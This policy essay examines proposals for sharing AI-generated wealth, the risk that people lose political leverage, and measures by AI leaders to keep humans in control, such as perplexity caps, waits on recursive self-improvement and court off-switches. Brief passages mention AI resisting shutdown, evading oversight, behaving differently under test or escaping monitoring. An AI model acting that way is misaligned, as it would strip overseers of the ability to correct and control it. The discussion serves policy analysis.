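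The debt is on course to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. If this kind of growth lowered the final figure by 49 points, the debt would still rise to about 126%, leaving no surplus to distribute. Amodei expects much faster growth. If the economy doubled to $60 trillion and capital received all the gain, a 15% tax on the extra $30 trillion would raise $4.5 trillion, enough for the basic income in the table. A 25.9% tax would raise $7.8 trillion. These calculations assume that existing taxes would raise as much as before, but they would raise less if wages collapsed.

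A basic income is therefore plausible in the very rich economy Amodei imagines, if the government taxes capital in general. It looks much harder if AI replaces workers without producing much growth. In the variation by Korinek and colleagues where GDP is only 7% higher, the entire gain would be about $2.1 trillion in an economy of today's size, a third less than the basic income would cost.

Even $1,000 a month would leave a person with no other income in poverty. Dynan and colleagues calculate that giving everyone, including children, $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. A payment of $15,000 would still be slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone. If the government replaced existing benefits with a basic income to save money, many poor and disabled people could end up with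 less.

### Objections from the right and the left

In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, Nicastro (2026) argues that higher taxes on companies and capital gains would reduce research and investment in start-ups. He also doubts that governments can manage a national fund, because state and local pension plans have built up $1.48 trillion in debt.

Dynan and colleagues agree that higher capital taxes would reduce investment and growth, especially if owners could move their money abroad. Amodei would reply that powerful AI makes growth robust enough to withstand the taxes, but nobody can rely on that growth before it happens. A consumption tax with an exemption for moderate spending might do less damage, because it could tax owners' gains when they spent them, even if they had made the profits abroad or years earlier. Pension plans get into debt because they promise fixed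 benefits. A fund that pays out only part of what it earns makes no such promise, though politicians could still interfere with its investments.

From the left, Futurism objects that a public wealth fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the tech industry instead of expanding programmes that already work. The objection is partly unfair to OpenAI, which also wants to strengthen unemployment insurance and other benefits, but the danger is real. Sanders says the public can't lose money on shares it gets for free, yet people who depend on the dividend would suffer if it stopped. Munis points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable in June. Diversified investments would reduce the risk, though shares of all kinds tend to fall in recessions, when more people lose their jobs.

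Others suspect the companies' motives. Tech Policy Press calls OpenAI's paper a "policymercial" because its section on helping workers start businesses with AI states no role for the government and reads like a product pitch. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that owned AI shares would lose money whenever a safety rule reduced their value. It already has a weaker financial interest in the companies' success because it taxes their profits. A fund that owned a little of every large company would have less reason to protect AI companies in particular.

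Public ownership doesn't guarantee that displaced workers get anything. Since January 2025 the US government has made 30 investments in strategic industries, worth $27 billion, and Schena notes that no rule reserves the income for any particular purpose. But Dynan and colleagues think public shares would be harder for a later Congress to take away than a tax. They also think shares would be harder for companies to avoid, because companies try to reduce their taxes to pay their shareholders more.

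Many Americans would prefer a public job to a payment. In a survey of 12,000 people that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% wanted a guaranteed public job if machines did almost all paid work, while 31% chose a universal payment. In the 1930s, two federal programmes each employed about 3 million people when the labour force was about 50 million. A programme that employed the same share of the labour force today would have about 10 million workers, roughly the number who would lose their jobs if unemployment rose from 4% to 10%. At $40,000 each, their wages would cost $400 billion a year, an eighth of the cost of the basic income. Dynan and colleagues think caring for children and old people would suit such a programme better than construction, which now needs more skill and equipment. If unemployment reached 20%, the government would have to find useful work for about 27 million people, at a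 cost of about $1.1 trillion a year.

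## Whether income without economic leverage protects people's influence

Suppose AI does nearly all the work, the government pays every adult a comfortable income, and elections continue as before. Strikes would do little economic damage, and taxes on wages would raise almost nothing, so a government that wanted to cut the payments or ignore an election would have less to fear from the public than governments do today.

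### Why the payments might not last

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls a payment can reduce it.
2. They hold back mainly because they depend on the people who receive it.
3. AI ends that dependence.
4. The payment therefore rests on goodwill, or on laws that other people control.

Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. It describes people who live on a basic income, "hoping the payments aren't reduced". Huang and Manning use the phrase "no representation without taxation" for their view that citizens become clients of the state once it mostly hands out money instead of collecting taxes.

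The economist Carvalho (2025) uses history to support the second premise in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. European elites in the 19th and 20th centuries gave up some wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories. AI could make strikes and riots less threatening, because machines keep producing during a strike and surveillance helps the police stop a protest early. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these systems help curb it. Elites who no longer feared or needed the public would have no incentive to fund a basic income. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk, a catastrophic outcome worth preparing for even if it is unlikely.

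Governments might also find it harder to collect the money. In Carvalho's example, a rich family owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, its payroll and the things it buys. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its household, it no longer sells or buys anything the government can tax. The example is extreme, since the family would still need to buy chips and raw materials, and a government could tax the land or the robots. But the government would have to pass those taxes against the owners' wishes.

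Amodei wrote that democracy ultimately rests on the leverage people have because the economy needs them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replied that this leverage will go away, and that he doesn't see "any distribution of wealth changing that inevitability". His objection is about power, since he accepts that there could be enough for everyone to live in abundance if people survive and stay in control.

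Mowshowitz states this without arguing for it, and the claim is more convincing for cash than for wealth in general. Someone who lives on a monthly payment has nothing to withhold, but the owner of a power station or data centre has something governments and companies need. He could answer that AI systems would end up running these assets whoever owned them. He worries more about AI systems acquiring wealth and influence of their own than about which people hold the wealth.

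The argument also leaves out how cheap the payments could become. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about a tenth of what the US economy produces today, but only about a hundredth if the economy grew tenfold. The payers would then save very little by cutting it. Some businesses would also want to keep it. A supermarket gains if chip makers and arms companies pay the tax and recipients spend the money on groceries. It gains nothing if it pays the tax itself, because it has to hand over groceries to get the money back. Low cost and business support make the payments safer, but they don't give recipients a say over anything else.

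### What happened in states that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state funded by AI with one funded by oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. An oil state earns little by building schools, because educating citizens doesn't increase its oil reserves. Drago and Laine call the same loss of incentive to invest in people under AI the "intelligence curse". It applies, they write, even to jobs that people would prefer humans to do. Parents may still want human teachers, but the teachers have no work if nobody has a reason to fund the schools.

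Oil money has had very different results across countries. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s and later each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

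Both countries had autocrats, so elections don't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This supports the pessimistic argument, because the public got its share because rulers feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They add that a ruler who buys off the public can always go back to repressing it.

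The wealthy Gulf monarchies show that people can have a secure income without much political influence. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, and citizens, a small minority of the population, have had generous public jobs and benefits for decades but can't vote their rulers out. Being needed doesn't guarantee influence either. The economy would stop without the foreign workers, yet they have almost no political influence, partly because the government can deport those who strike. People therefore need to be able to withhold their work safely, which requires legal rights as well as economic importance.

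AI could be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. Oil states also need people to staff their armies and offices. But a government can control an oil field more easily than a technology that many companies and countries can run. Carvalho considers what would happen if advanced AI became cheap everywhere. The leading AI companies would have less power, but people who already had capital and connections could use AI in place of workers, so the public would still lose its leverage.

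### Norway, Alaska and pensioners

Norway has avoided the usual problems of oil wealth. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and the country remains a healthy democracy. But when Norway found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine therefore warn that other countries can't easily copy it. Their warning applies more to countries that would have to build such institutions while AI was taking over the work than to the United States or Britain, whose institutions are also old.

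Norway is also a weaker precedent because oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and much of the rest comes from people who work and shop. Its success shows that democracy can survive when the government needs its people somewhat less, but not what happens when the government hardly needs them at all.

Drago and Laine would not be satisfied even with a state that permanently shared its wealth as Norway does. In their best case, everyone has a great standard of living, but people who start without capital can't get ahead or change society, because money buys better work from AI than anybody can do. Children's place in society would depend on whether their parents owned the right assets when AI took over people's work. People would have very little influence in such a society, though some might be happy with it.

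Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but doesn't guarantee the dividend, which is paid under a state law. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividends, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaskans had jobs and votes at the time, so a payment can shrink even when its recipients have leverage. But they could also vote for someone else, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised larger dividends.

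Pensioners are the best example for the optimists. They do no paid work and can't go on strike, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960, in *Flemming v. Nestor*, that workers have no property right to their future Social Security benefits, so Congress can cut them. Pensioners are protected because they vote in large numbers, and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

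A universal income would have even more defenders than pensions do, because every voter would receive it. But pensioners live among workers, whom the government still has to please, and an official who cancelled an election to cut pensions would face strikes and disobedient soldiers. If the government needed nobody's cooperation, pensioners' votes would be no safer than anyone else's. The example of pensioners therefore shows that one group can keep its influence without working, but not that a whole population can.

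People with strong AI of their own might also organise better. Drago and Laine acknowledge that a new political movement could grow quickly if people without jobs could spend all their time on politics, or if AI gave them a new way to act together. But they expect AI to replace workers before the tools and institutions such a movement needs are ready.

### Cash, ownership and control

The proposals to share AI's wealth give people different amounts of influence.

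| What people receive | How they could lose the income | What they could influence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Politicians cut the payment | Only what their money buys | Amodei's basic income |
| Ownership without votes | The company or fund keeps the profits, or people sell their shares | Nothing the company decides | OpenAI's public wealth fund, Anthropic's capital accounts |
| Ownership with control | Politicians take the shares, or the people who cast the votes ignore the public | What AI companies build, sell and refuse to do | Sanders's bill |

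Cash is the fastest way to help someone who has lost a job, and people with secure incomes can at least spend time on politics. But the LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* argues that a basic income leaves technology, production and data with the same few owners.

Huang and Manning prefer to spread assets early, before the owners of AI become powerful enough to avoid taxes. They borrow the idea of a "property-owning democracy" from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought wide ownership would give citizens more equal political influence. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which helped American veterans pay for education, homes and businesses. The veterans then earned their living in an economy that needed them, so the bill's success doesn't show that assets can replace the leverage people get from working.

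Shares are still safer than cash in one respect, because seizing the public's shares would frighten every other shareholder, including rich ones, while trimming a benefit frightens only the people who receive it. But if a public fund holds the shares, politicians can decide how much of the return to pay out, as they do in Alaska. If people hold the shares themselves, politicians have less power over the income, but anyone short of money may sell, and enough sales would concentrate ownership again.

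Taxing AI to pay for a basic income could create the problem that Drago and Laine fear, because the treasury would depend on AI companies for revenue as oil states depend on oil. Shares in personal accounts avoid this, since the dividends go straight to citizens. But shares without votes give their owners nothing to withhold, so they can't stop a company from selling surveillance software to a government or make it pay a dividend.

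Owning and controlling AI companies could replace some of the leverage that people lose with their jobs. If the public could block AI companies' actions, governments and businesses would have to bargain with the public again. Mowshowitz's claim that no distribution of wealth would help is therefore too broad, at least while people still direct the companies they own.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), is the clearest attempt to protect people's influence. Fortune (2026) described the plan as giving ordinary Americans voting rights and creating as many public seats on company boards as there are other seats. However, Sanders's office says that a seven-member commission would cast the votes instead of citizens, and that the president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, subject to Senate approval. The commission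 would also choose the public's representatives on company boards, according to *An End to AI Competition*, a critical account by American Action Forum.

If each share carries one vote, half the shares would let the commission block a decision but not pass one on its own. This would be a check on the companies as long as elections work. If a president stopped respecting elections, the commission could give that president a veto over the whole AI industry. Citizens could avoid this by voting their own shares, perhaps through representatives they chose and could replace, but most small shareholders today don't vote.

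### Where the leaders' proposals fall

Amodei's own proposals are mostly cash, such as the tax-funded basic income that Fortune reported. Anthropic also proposes capital accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, and its economic research fund will study how to build "worker stakes in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives". The company's policy framework doesn't mention shareholder voting rights. This omission is odd because, of the three leaders, Amodei says most clearly that democracy depends on people's economic leverage, which neither payments nor non-voting shares restore.

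Altman has moved from favoring cash payments toward favoring shared ownership. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks quotes him as saying that he believes in universal basic income less than he once did, and now wants "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". The public wealth fund fits this shift, but in the passages Gardels quotes, OpenAI promises citizens a stake and the returns, not a vote in the companies. Altman has also suggested an annual levy of company shares, but the proposal doesn't specify whether the shares would carry votes or who would cast them, so it is unclear whether the levy would amount to control. His plan to give the US government 5% of OpenAI would do less for citizens and, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out, would give the government a financial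 interest in decisions about releasing OpenAI's models.

Altman's idea of "universal basic compute" resembles the compute budget in *Three Observations*. People could use, resell or donate their share of a future model's computing power, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. But the machines would stay in the AI company's data centres, and the company could switch them off. A share would give its owner real leverage only if courts could make the company honour it.

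Hassabis can't be placed on this scale, because he has proposed no payment or form of public ownership.

### What evidence could settle it

Research on oil and democracy is the nearest thing to a test of this question, but economists and political scientists disagree about it. Krugman calls the resource curse a "familiar though controversial" proposition. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil. The study found no such decline in countries that were already fairly democratic, which is encouraging for today's democracies.

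Other researchers doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took much more of the profit from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on how much of the oil money the government receives without having to tax its citizens, and a government that taxed AI heavily would be in a similar position.

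Changes in government budgets could be an early warning that people are losing influence. In 2022 corporate taxes made up, on average, 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine expect this share to rise toward the levels at which Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, about 30% and 75%. A rise alone would show only that governments needed workers' taxes less. The pessimists would have stronger evidence if the governments with the most AI revenue also started to spend less on schools and health, or to ignore election promises more often, even though they could easily afford to keep them. If those governments stayed as responsive as the others through several elections, the optimists would have better evidence than the examples of Norway and pensioners.

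## Proposals to keep decisions in human hands

People have leverage when others need their work, and neither an income nor a shareholding fully replaces it. Rules about what AI may decide and how fast companies may improve it are another way to protect people's influence. In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how people could lose control, and on November 30 Altman and Amodei each published a proposal to prevent that.

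### The exchange of November 2026

The exchange began on 18 November with the New York Times interview in which Altman called handing control to AI a "terrible idea". According to EconoTimes, he said people in Silicon Valley were increasingly considering or even arguing for it. He mostly treated control as something people will keep unless they give it away.

Four days later Alexandr Wang of Meta published an essay about recursive self-improvement, a case where refusing isn't enough. AI systems would build their successors with no human help, and Wang argued that this could eventually outpace people's ability to steer the systems, EconoTimes reports. Elon Musk endorsed the warning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that current systems still fail at routine tasks children can handle, and cited the weaknesses of self-driving cars and robots. That objection does little to ease Wang's fear,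 because an AI doesn't need to drive or use its hands to write the next model's code.

Amodei answered on 25 November that AI could do bounded work on its own, such as operating vehicles, designing cancer drugs and building software from start to finish, but that people should decide how their societies are governed. He said that governing more efficiently or safely would not make an AI's decisions legitimate. This principle is stronger than Altman's because it still applies if AI turns out to be very good at governing.

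Software is a difficult example for Wang, though. In June, Anthropic said that Claude was responsible for more than 80% of the code accepted into its codebase, and its stock market filing described successive models speeding each other up as a "closed loop". Each piece of code is a bounded task, but the pieces together make up the process that he thinks people may become unable to steer.

The AI scholar Gary Marcus supported democratic oversight but pointed out that ordinary people have little say in whether companies release potentially dangerous products. The choice Altman described therefore belongs mostly to him and his competitors. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thought enforceable rules mattered more than guessing when superintelligence will arrive. Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid its systems from resisting shutdown, avoiding oversight or behaving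 differently when they detect a test.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

In their OpenAI statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman added on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human abilities grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is a sensible place to start because a company needs to see what its model is doing to judge whether its other safeguards work.

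OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed, then

perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a cap on intelligence would set a minimum perplexity.

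The case for this measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large amount of data (Pachocki, 2026). Predicting data is equivalent to compressing it, because predictable text takes less space to store. At a perplexity of 8, each token takes 3 bits on average, and at a perplexity of 4 it takes 2. If Pachocki is right, perplexity tracks the source of a model's abilities, whereas an ordinary benchmark tracks one ability at a time. A company can also measure perplexity during training and stop before the model is finished.

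He published OpenAI's scores even though they show competitors where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026) praised this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and quoted an employee of the AI evaluator METR who, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and a limit on computing power would not account for that.

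But perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A cap just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would restrain more of today's progress. But companies could respond by putting more effort into the later stages.

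Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models each need 200 bits to encode a passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, it uses 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4. The other predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 80 longer tokens, so it uses 2.5 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.7. Companies could fix this by counting bits per character, but they would still have to agree on a test text that was not in any of their models' training data.

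A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Even small language models of the early 2020s were better than people at guessing the next word, though they were plainly less intelligent. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Companies would have to build and test a model to learn what its score means, which makes perplexity a poor basis for a limit set in advance.

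OpenAI hasn't proposed a starting limit or a timetable for raising it. Constantin points out that the statement also doesn't name anyone to check that companies comply, or a penalty for those that don't. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea itself. Drug companies also have to show that smaller trials were safe before moving to larger ones, and this restrains them because a regulator can refuse. OpenAI's limits would do little to restrain companies that judged their own evidence.

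Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). OpenAI's proposal has no such enforcer. The department would still need a way to tell which models to ban, so it would face much the same measurement problem.

### Amodei's speed limit

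Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a few hours before the OpenAI statement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down enough to get through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" safely. He first called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. He expected progress to feel fast even after the slowdown.

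The November essay outlines a US law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and govern the pace of frontier AI as a whole. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

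The speed limit addresses Wang's fear directly. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. According to Landymore, Amodei acknowledged that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 days he has called for.

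A 14-day wait would hardly slow the company at first. If it takes 120 days to get from one model to the next, the wait makes the cycle at most 12% longer, and staff can keep working with the older model in the meantime. But if AI cut those 120 days to 10, the wait would more than double the cycle. However fast development became, the company could build no more than 26 successive models a year, each helping to build the next, or six with a 60-day wait. The rule could therefore stop a sudden runaway in development, provided that people use the time to test the new model and can extend the wait if they find something wrong.

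Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". The postponement happens once, while the 14-day wait recurs with every frontier model.

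Voluntary steps like these rely on what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is a substantive reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe competition as pushing people out of decisions. The race should work best for practices that recruits admire and that require little sacrifice from companies. A company could lose its lead during a long wait, so the wait would probably have to be required by law.

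Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised the September version of the plan for this reason. Amodei had compared outside evaluators at Anthropic to bank regulators, but banks listen to regulators because the government can punish them. Amodei's November outline partly answers the objection by proposing legislation that includes evaluators. They would have the force Karpf wants if Congress passed the law with serious penalties.

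### Earlier rules for governments and companies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed rules to stop governments from using AI against their own citizens. Fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. To ensure this, a court or legal panel could hold an off switch, or the makers could train the weapons to seek out legitimate oversight, or both. The off switch looks safer because it depends less on who trained the weapon. He would also ban the armed forces, and ideally the police, from using these weapons domestically.

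Amodei also wants to close a gap in American privacy law that lets government agencies buy data people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk. Before AI, analysts could not read all of this data, but an AI could use it to infer the private thoughts of a whole population.

He proposes a right to AI advice, under which anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that action. He suggests basing this right on existing guarantees, such as due process or the constitutional right to a lawyer.

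For companies, he proposes regulation modelled on aviation. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only on the basis of those risks, so that officials could not use the power to favour their political friends. He also thinks AI companies need more internal separation of power than ordinary firms.

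Amodei's example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. In 2023, Anthropic said that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of its board. Such a trust can protect the mission from shareholders who want more profit, but it does less to protect the public from Anthropic, because the public doesn't choose the trustees. Amodei says the industry should look for structures that go further.

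OpenAI described similar goals in its April 2026 policy paper and again in June, when Altman and Pachocki wrote that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed" and that powerful systems must remain subject to human control. Amodei's proposals are more specific about which uses of AI a court or legislature should forbid.

### Giving control away or having it seized

People could deliberately give control to AI because they believe it would govern better. A government, a company or an AI system could also seize control. Or people could lose control through many small delegations, each sensible, without anyone deciding that AI should be in charge. The table shows how much each proposal would help.

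| Proposal | Control given away | Control seized | Many small delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Some help: no AI far above people to hand it to | Helps against an AI, less against its owners | Little: weaker AI can still replace officials |
| Amodei's line between governing and bounded tasks | Strong in principle | Little: a usurper would ignore it | Little: small tasks add up |
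| A wait before new models build others | None | Some: time to find a dangerous model | Some, but only in AI research |
| Court control of autonomous weapons, and a ban at home | None | Strong while courts have authority | None |
| Limits on bulk data | None | Some: surveillance gets harder | None |
| Citizens' right to equally capable AI | None | Some | The most, in individual cases |
| Testing and checks on AI companies | None | Some | Little |

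Amodei's principle that people should govern is hard to apply when voters want AI to take over. He says that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and a referendum might be one. The best reply is that today's voters have no right to bind later voters. They could let an AI run the budget for four years, as they let a government do, but a permanent transfer would deny later voters that choice. His principle should therefore also require that people can take back whatever they delegate.

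Most of the proposals are meant to prevent a seizure of power. These are also the easiest to write into law, since a law can ban drones from firing on citizens or agencies from buying their data. Hassabis's July framework would likewise test frontier models before release to find dangerous ones. Small delegations of decisions to AI are harder to forbid because no single one is an abuse.

### A public agency that can no longer check its advice

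An agency that decides 50,000 disability claims a year might start using an AI to recommend a yes or no, while officials still decide each case. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the officials in 6%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they would disagree about 3,900 times a year. The official would be wrong in about 2,900 of those cases and the AI in about 900.

A sensible manager would tell officials to overrule the AI less often, since they are wrong three times out of four when they do, and would later employ fewer of them. But the agency discovered the AI's mistakes through the other 900 disagreements. After ten years, few of the remaining officials have ever decided a claim themselves, and nobody knows whether the AI's error rate is still 2% or has risen to 5%. The head of the agency signs every decision and can't explain any of them. Altman imagined a president in the same position,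 able only to follow an AI's recommendations, but the agency reaches it through ordinary good management.

Most of the proposals would allow this. OpenAI's limits and Sanders's ban might not apply, because the AI doesn't have to be superintelligent. It could pass tests for all four risks in Amodei's June essay, which don't include an official's loss of skill. The 14-day wait applies only to using AI to build other AI. The system could also follow Microsoft's code by never resisting shutdown or hiding from oversight.

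OpenAI's first threshold, whether people can monitor what models do, comes closer. Monitoring may show that a model isn't deceiving anyone or trying to escape. But an honest model can still be wrong about whether a particular claimant is too ill to work, and someone has to understand the case to know whether it is.

Amodei's distinction between governing and bounded tasks also fails here. Deciding one claim is a bounded task, but deciding 50,000 sets the country's disability policy in practice. If the AI became slightly stricter about back pain, thousands of people could lose their benefits without any vote in the legislature. Amodei would presumably say that setting the standard is governing and that people should do it, but someone would first have to notice that the standard had changed.

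His proposed right to AI advice would do the most to keep decisions in human hands. If the agency refused a claim, the claimant could use an equally capable AI to find the mistake and appeal, which would restore a check that the officials can no longer provide. The right would also remove one disadvantage of citizens' AI advocates, which is that the state might have better models. But it applies only when the government acts against someone, so nobody would use it to challenge payments made by mistake or a budget that the AI had drafted. A tribunal would also have to judge between the two AIs, and if it relied on a third AI to do so, officials would have lost control of appeals as well.

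The off switch that Amodei suggests for weapons would be less useful at an agency that pays disability benefits. A court can switch off a drone and leave the public safer. If it switched off the agency's AI after most of the officials had gone, disabled people would stop receiving money, so judges would be very reluctant to do it. The switch would remain usable only if the agency could still work without the AI.

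Officials could decide a random 5% of claims without seeing the AI's answer. At three hours each, these 2,500 claims would take 7,500 hours a year, or four or five full-time staff. Comparing the officials' decisions with the AI's would show when the AI's standards had changed, and the agency would keep some staff who knew how to do the job. Independent evaluators of the kind Amodei wants inside AI companies could run the comparison, although the five elements of his proposed law cover the companies that build AI, not the agencies that use it.

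This would work only while a careful person can still recognise a right decision, so it suits disability claims better than defence planning, where a mistake may not show for years. It would also be hard to defend in a budget meeting. At the error rates above, the officials would get about 100 more of their 2,500 claims wrong each year than the AI would, unless the agency reviewed every disagreement before telling the claimant.

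## Whether the companies' conduct matches their leaders' words

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all called for rules that would bind their own companies. Public filings show a good deal about the companies' political spending, but less about what they will pay for the remedies they propose.

### Laws they supported and opposed

Anthropic has the strongest record on state laws. Amodei writes that the company helped pass transparency laws for AI developers in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic has since moved toward supporting stricter rules. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments should be able to fine companies for unsafe practices and ultimately slow or block models that could cause a catastrophe.

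OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047. In their March 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI strategy, both asked for federal rules that would override state laws on advanced models. Congress had no such rules ready, so an override would have left very little in force, although a company can want a single national rule and still want it to be strict. Briefly's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reports that OpenAI lobbied against state safety rules because they might hamper innovation and help China.

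A more serious allegation comes from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for SB 53. He accuses OpenAI of intimidating the bill's supporters. He says the company used its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics and implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Calvin was OpenAI's opponent in the dispute over the bill, so his account needs corroboration.

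### Lobbying

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spends far more on federal lobbying than Anthropic or OpenAI. The table's 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Tech Oversight and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

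| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $13.1 million | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Axios gives a lower figure for Google's second-quarter lobbying spending, $3.57 million. Spending kept rising after June. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier.

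Alphabet employed 111 lobbyists in the second quarter, but it would be unfair to attribute their work to Hassabis. He ran only one of Alphabet's subsidiaries, and lobbying disclosures don't identify which executive chose a company's positions. He has had trouble getting his way inside Google before. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of negotiations in which DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure. He may have more influence as Alphabet's chief scientist, a post he has held since August 2026, but no public evidence shows how much he has over lobbying.

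### Election money

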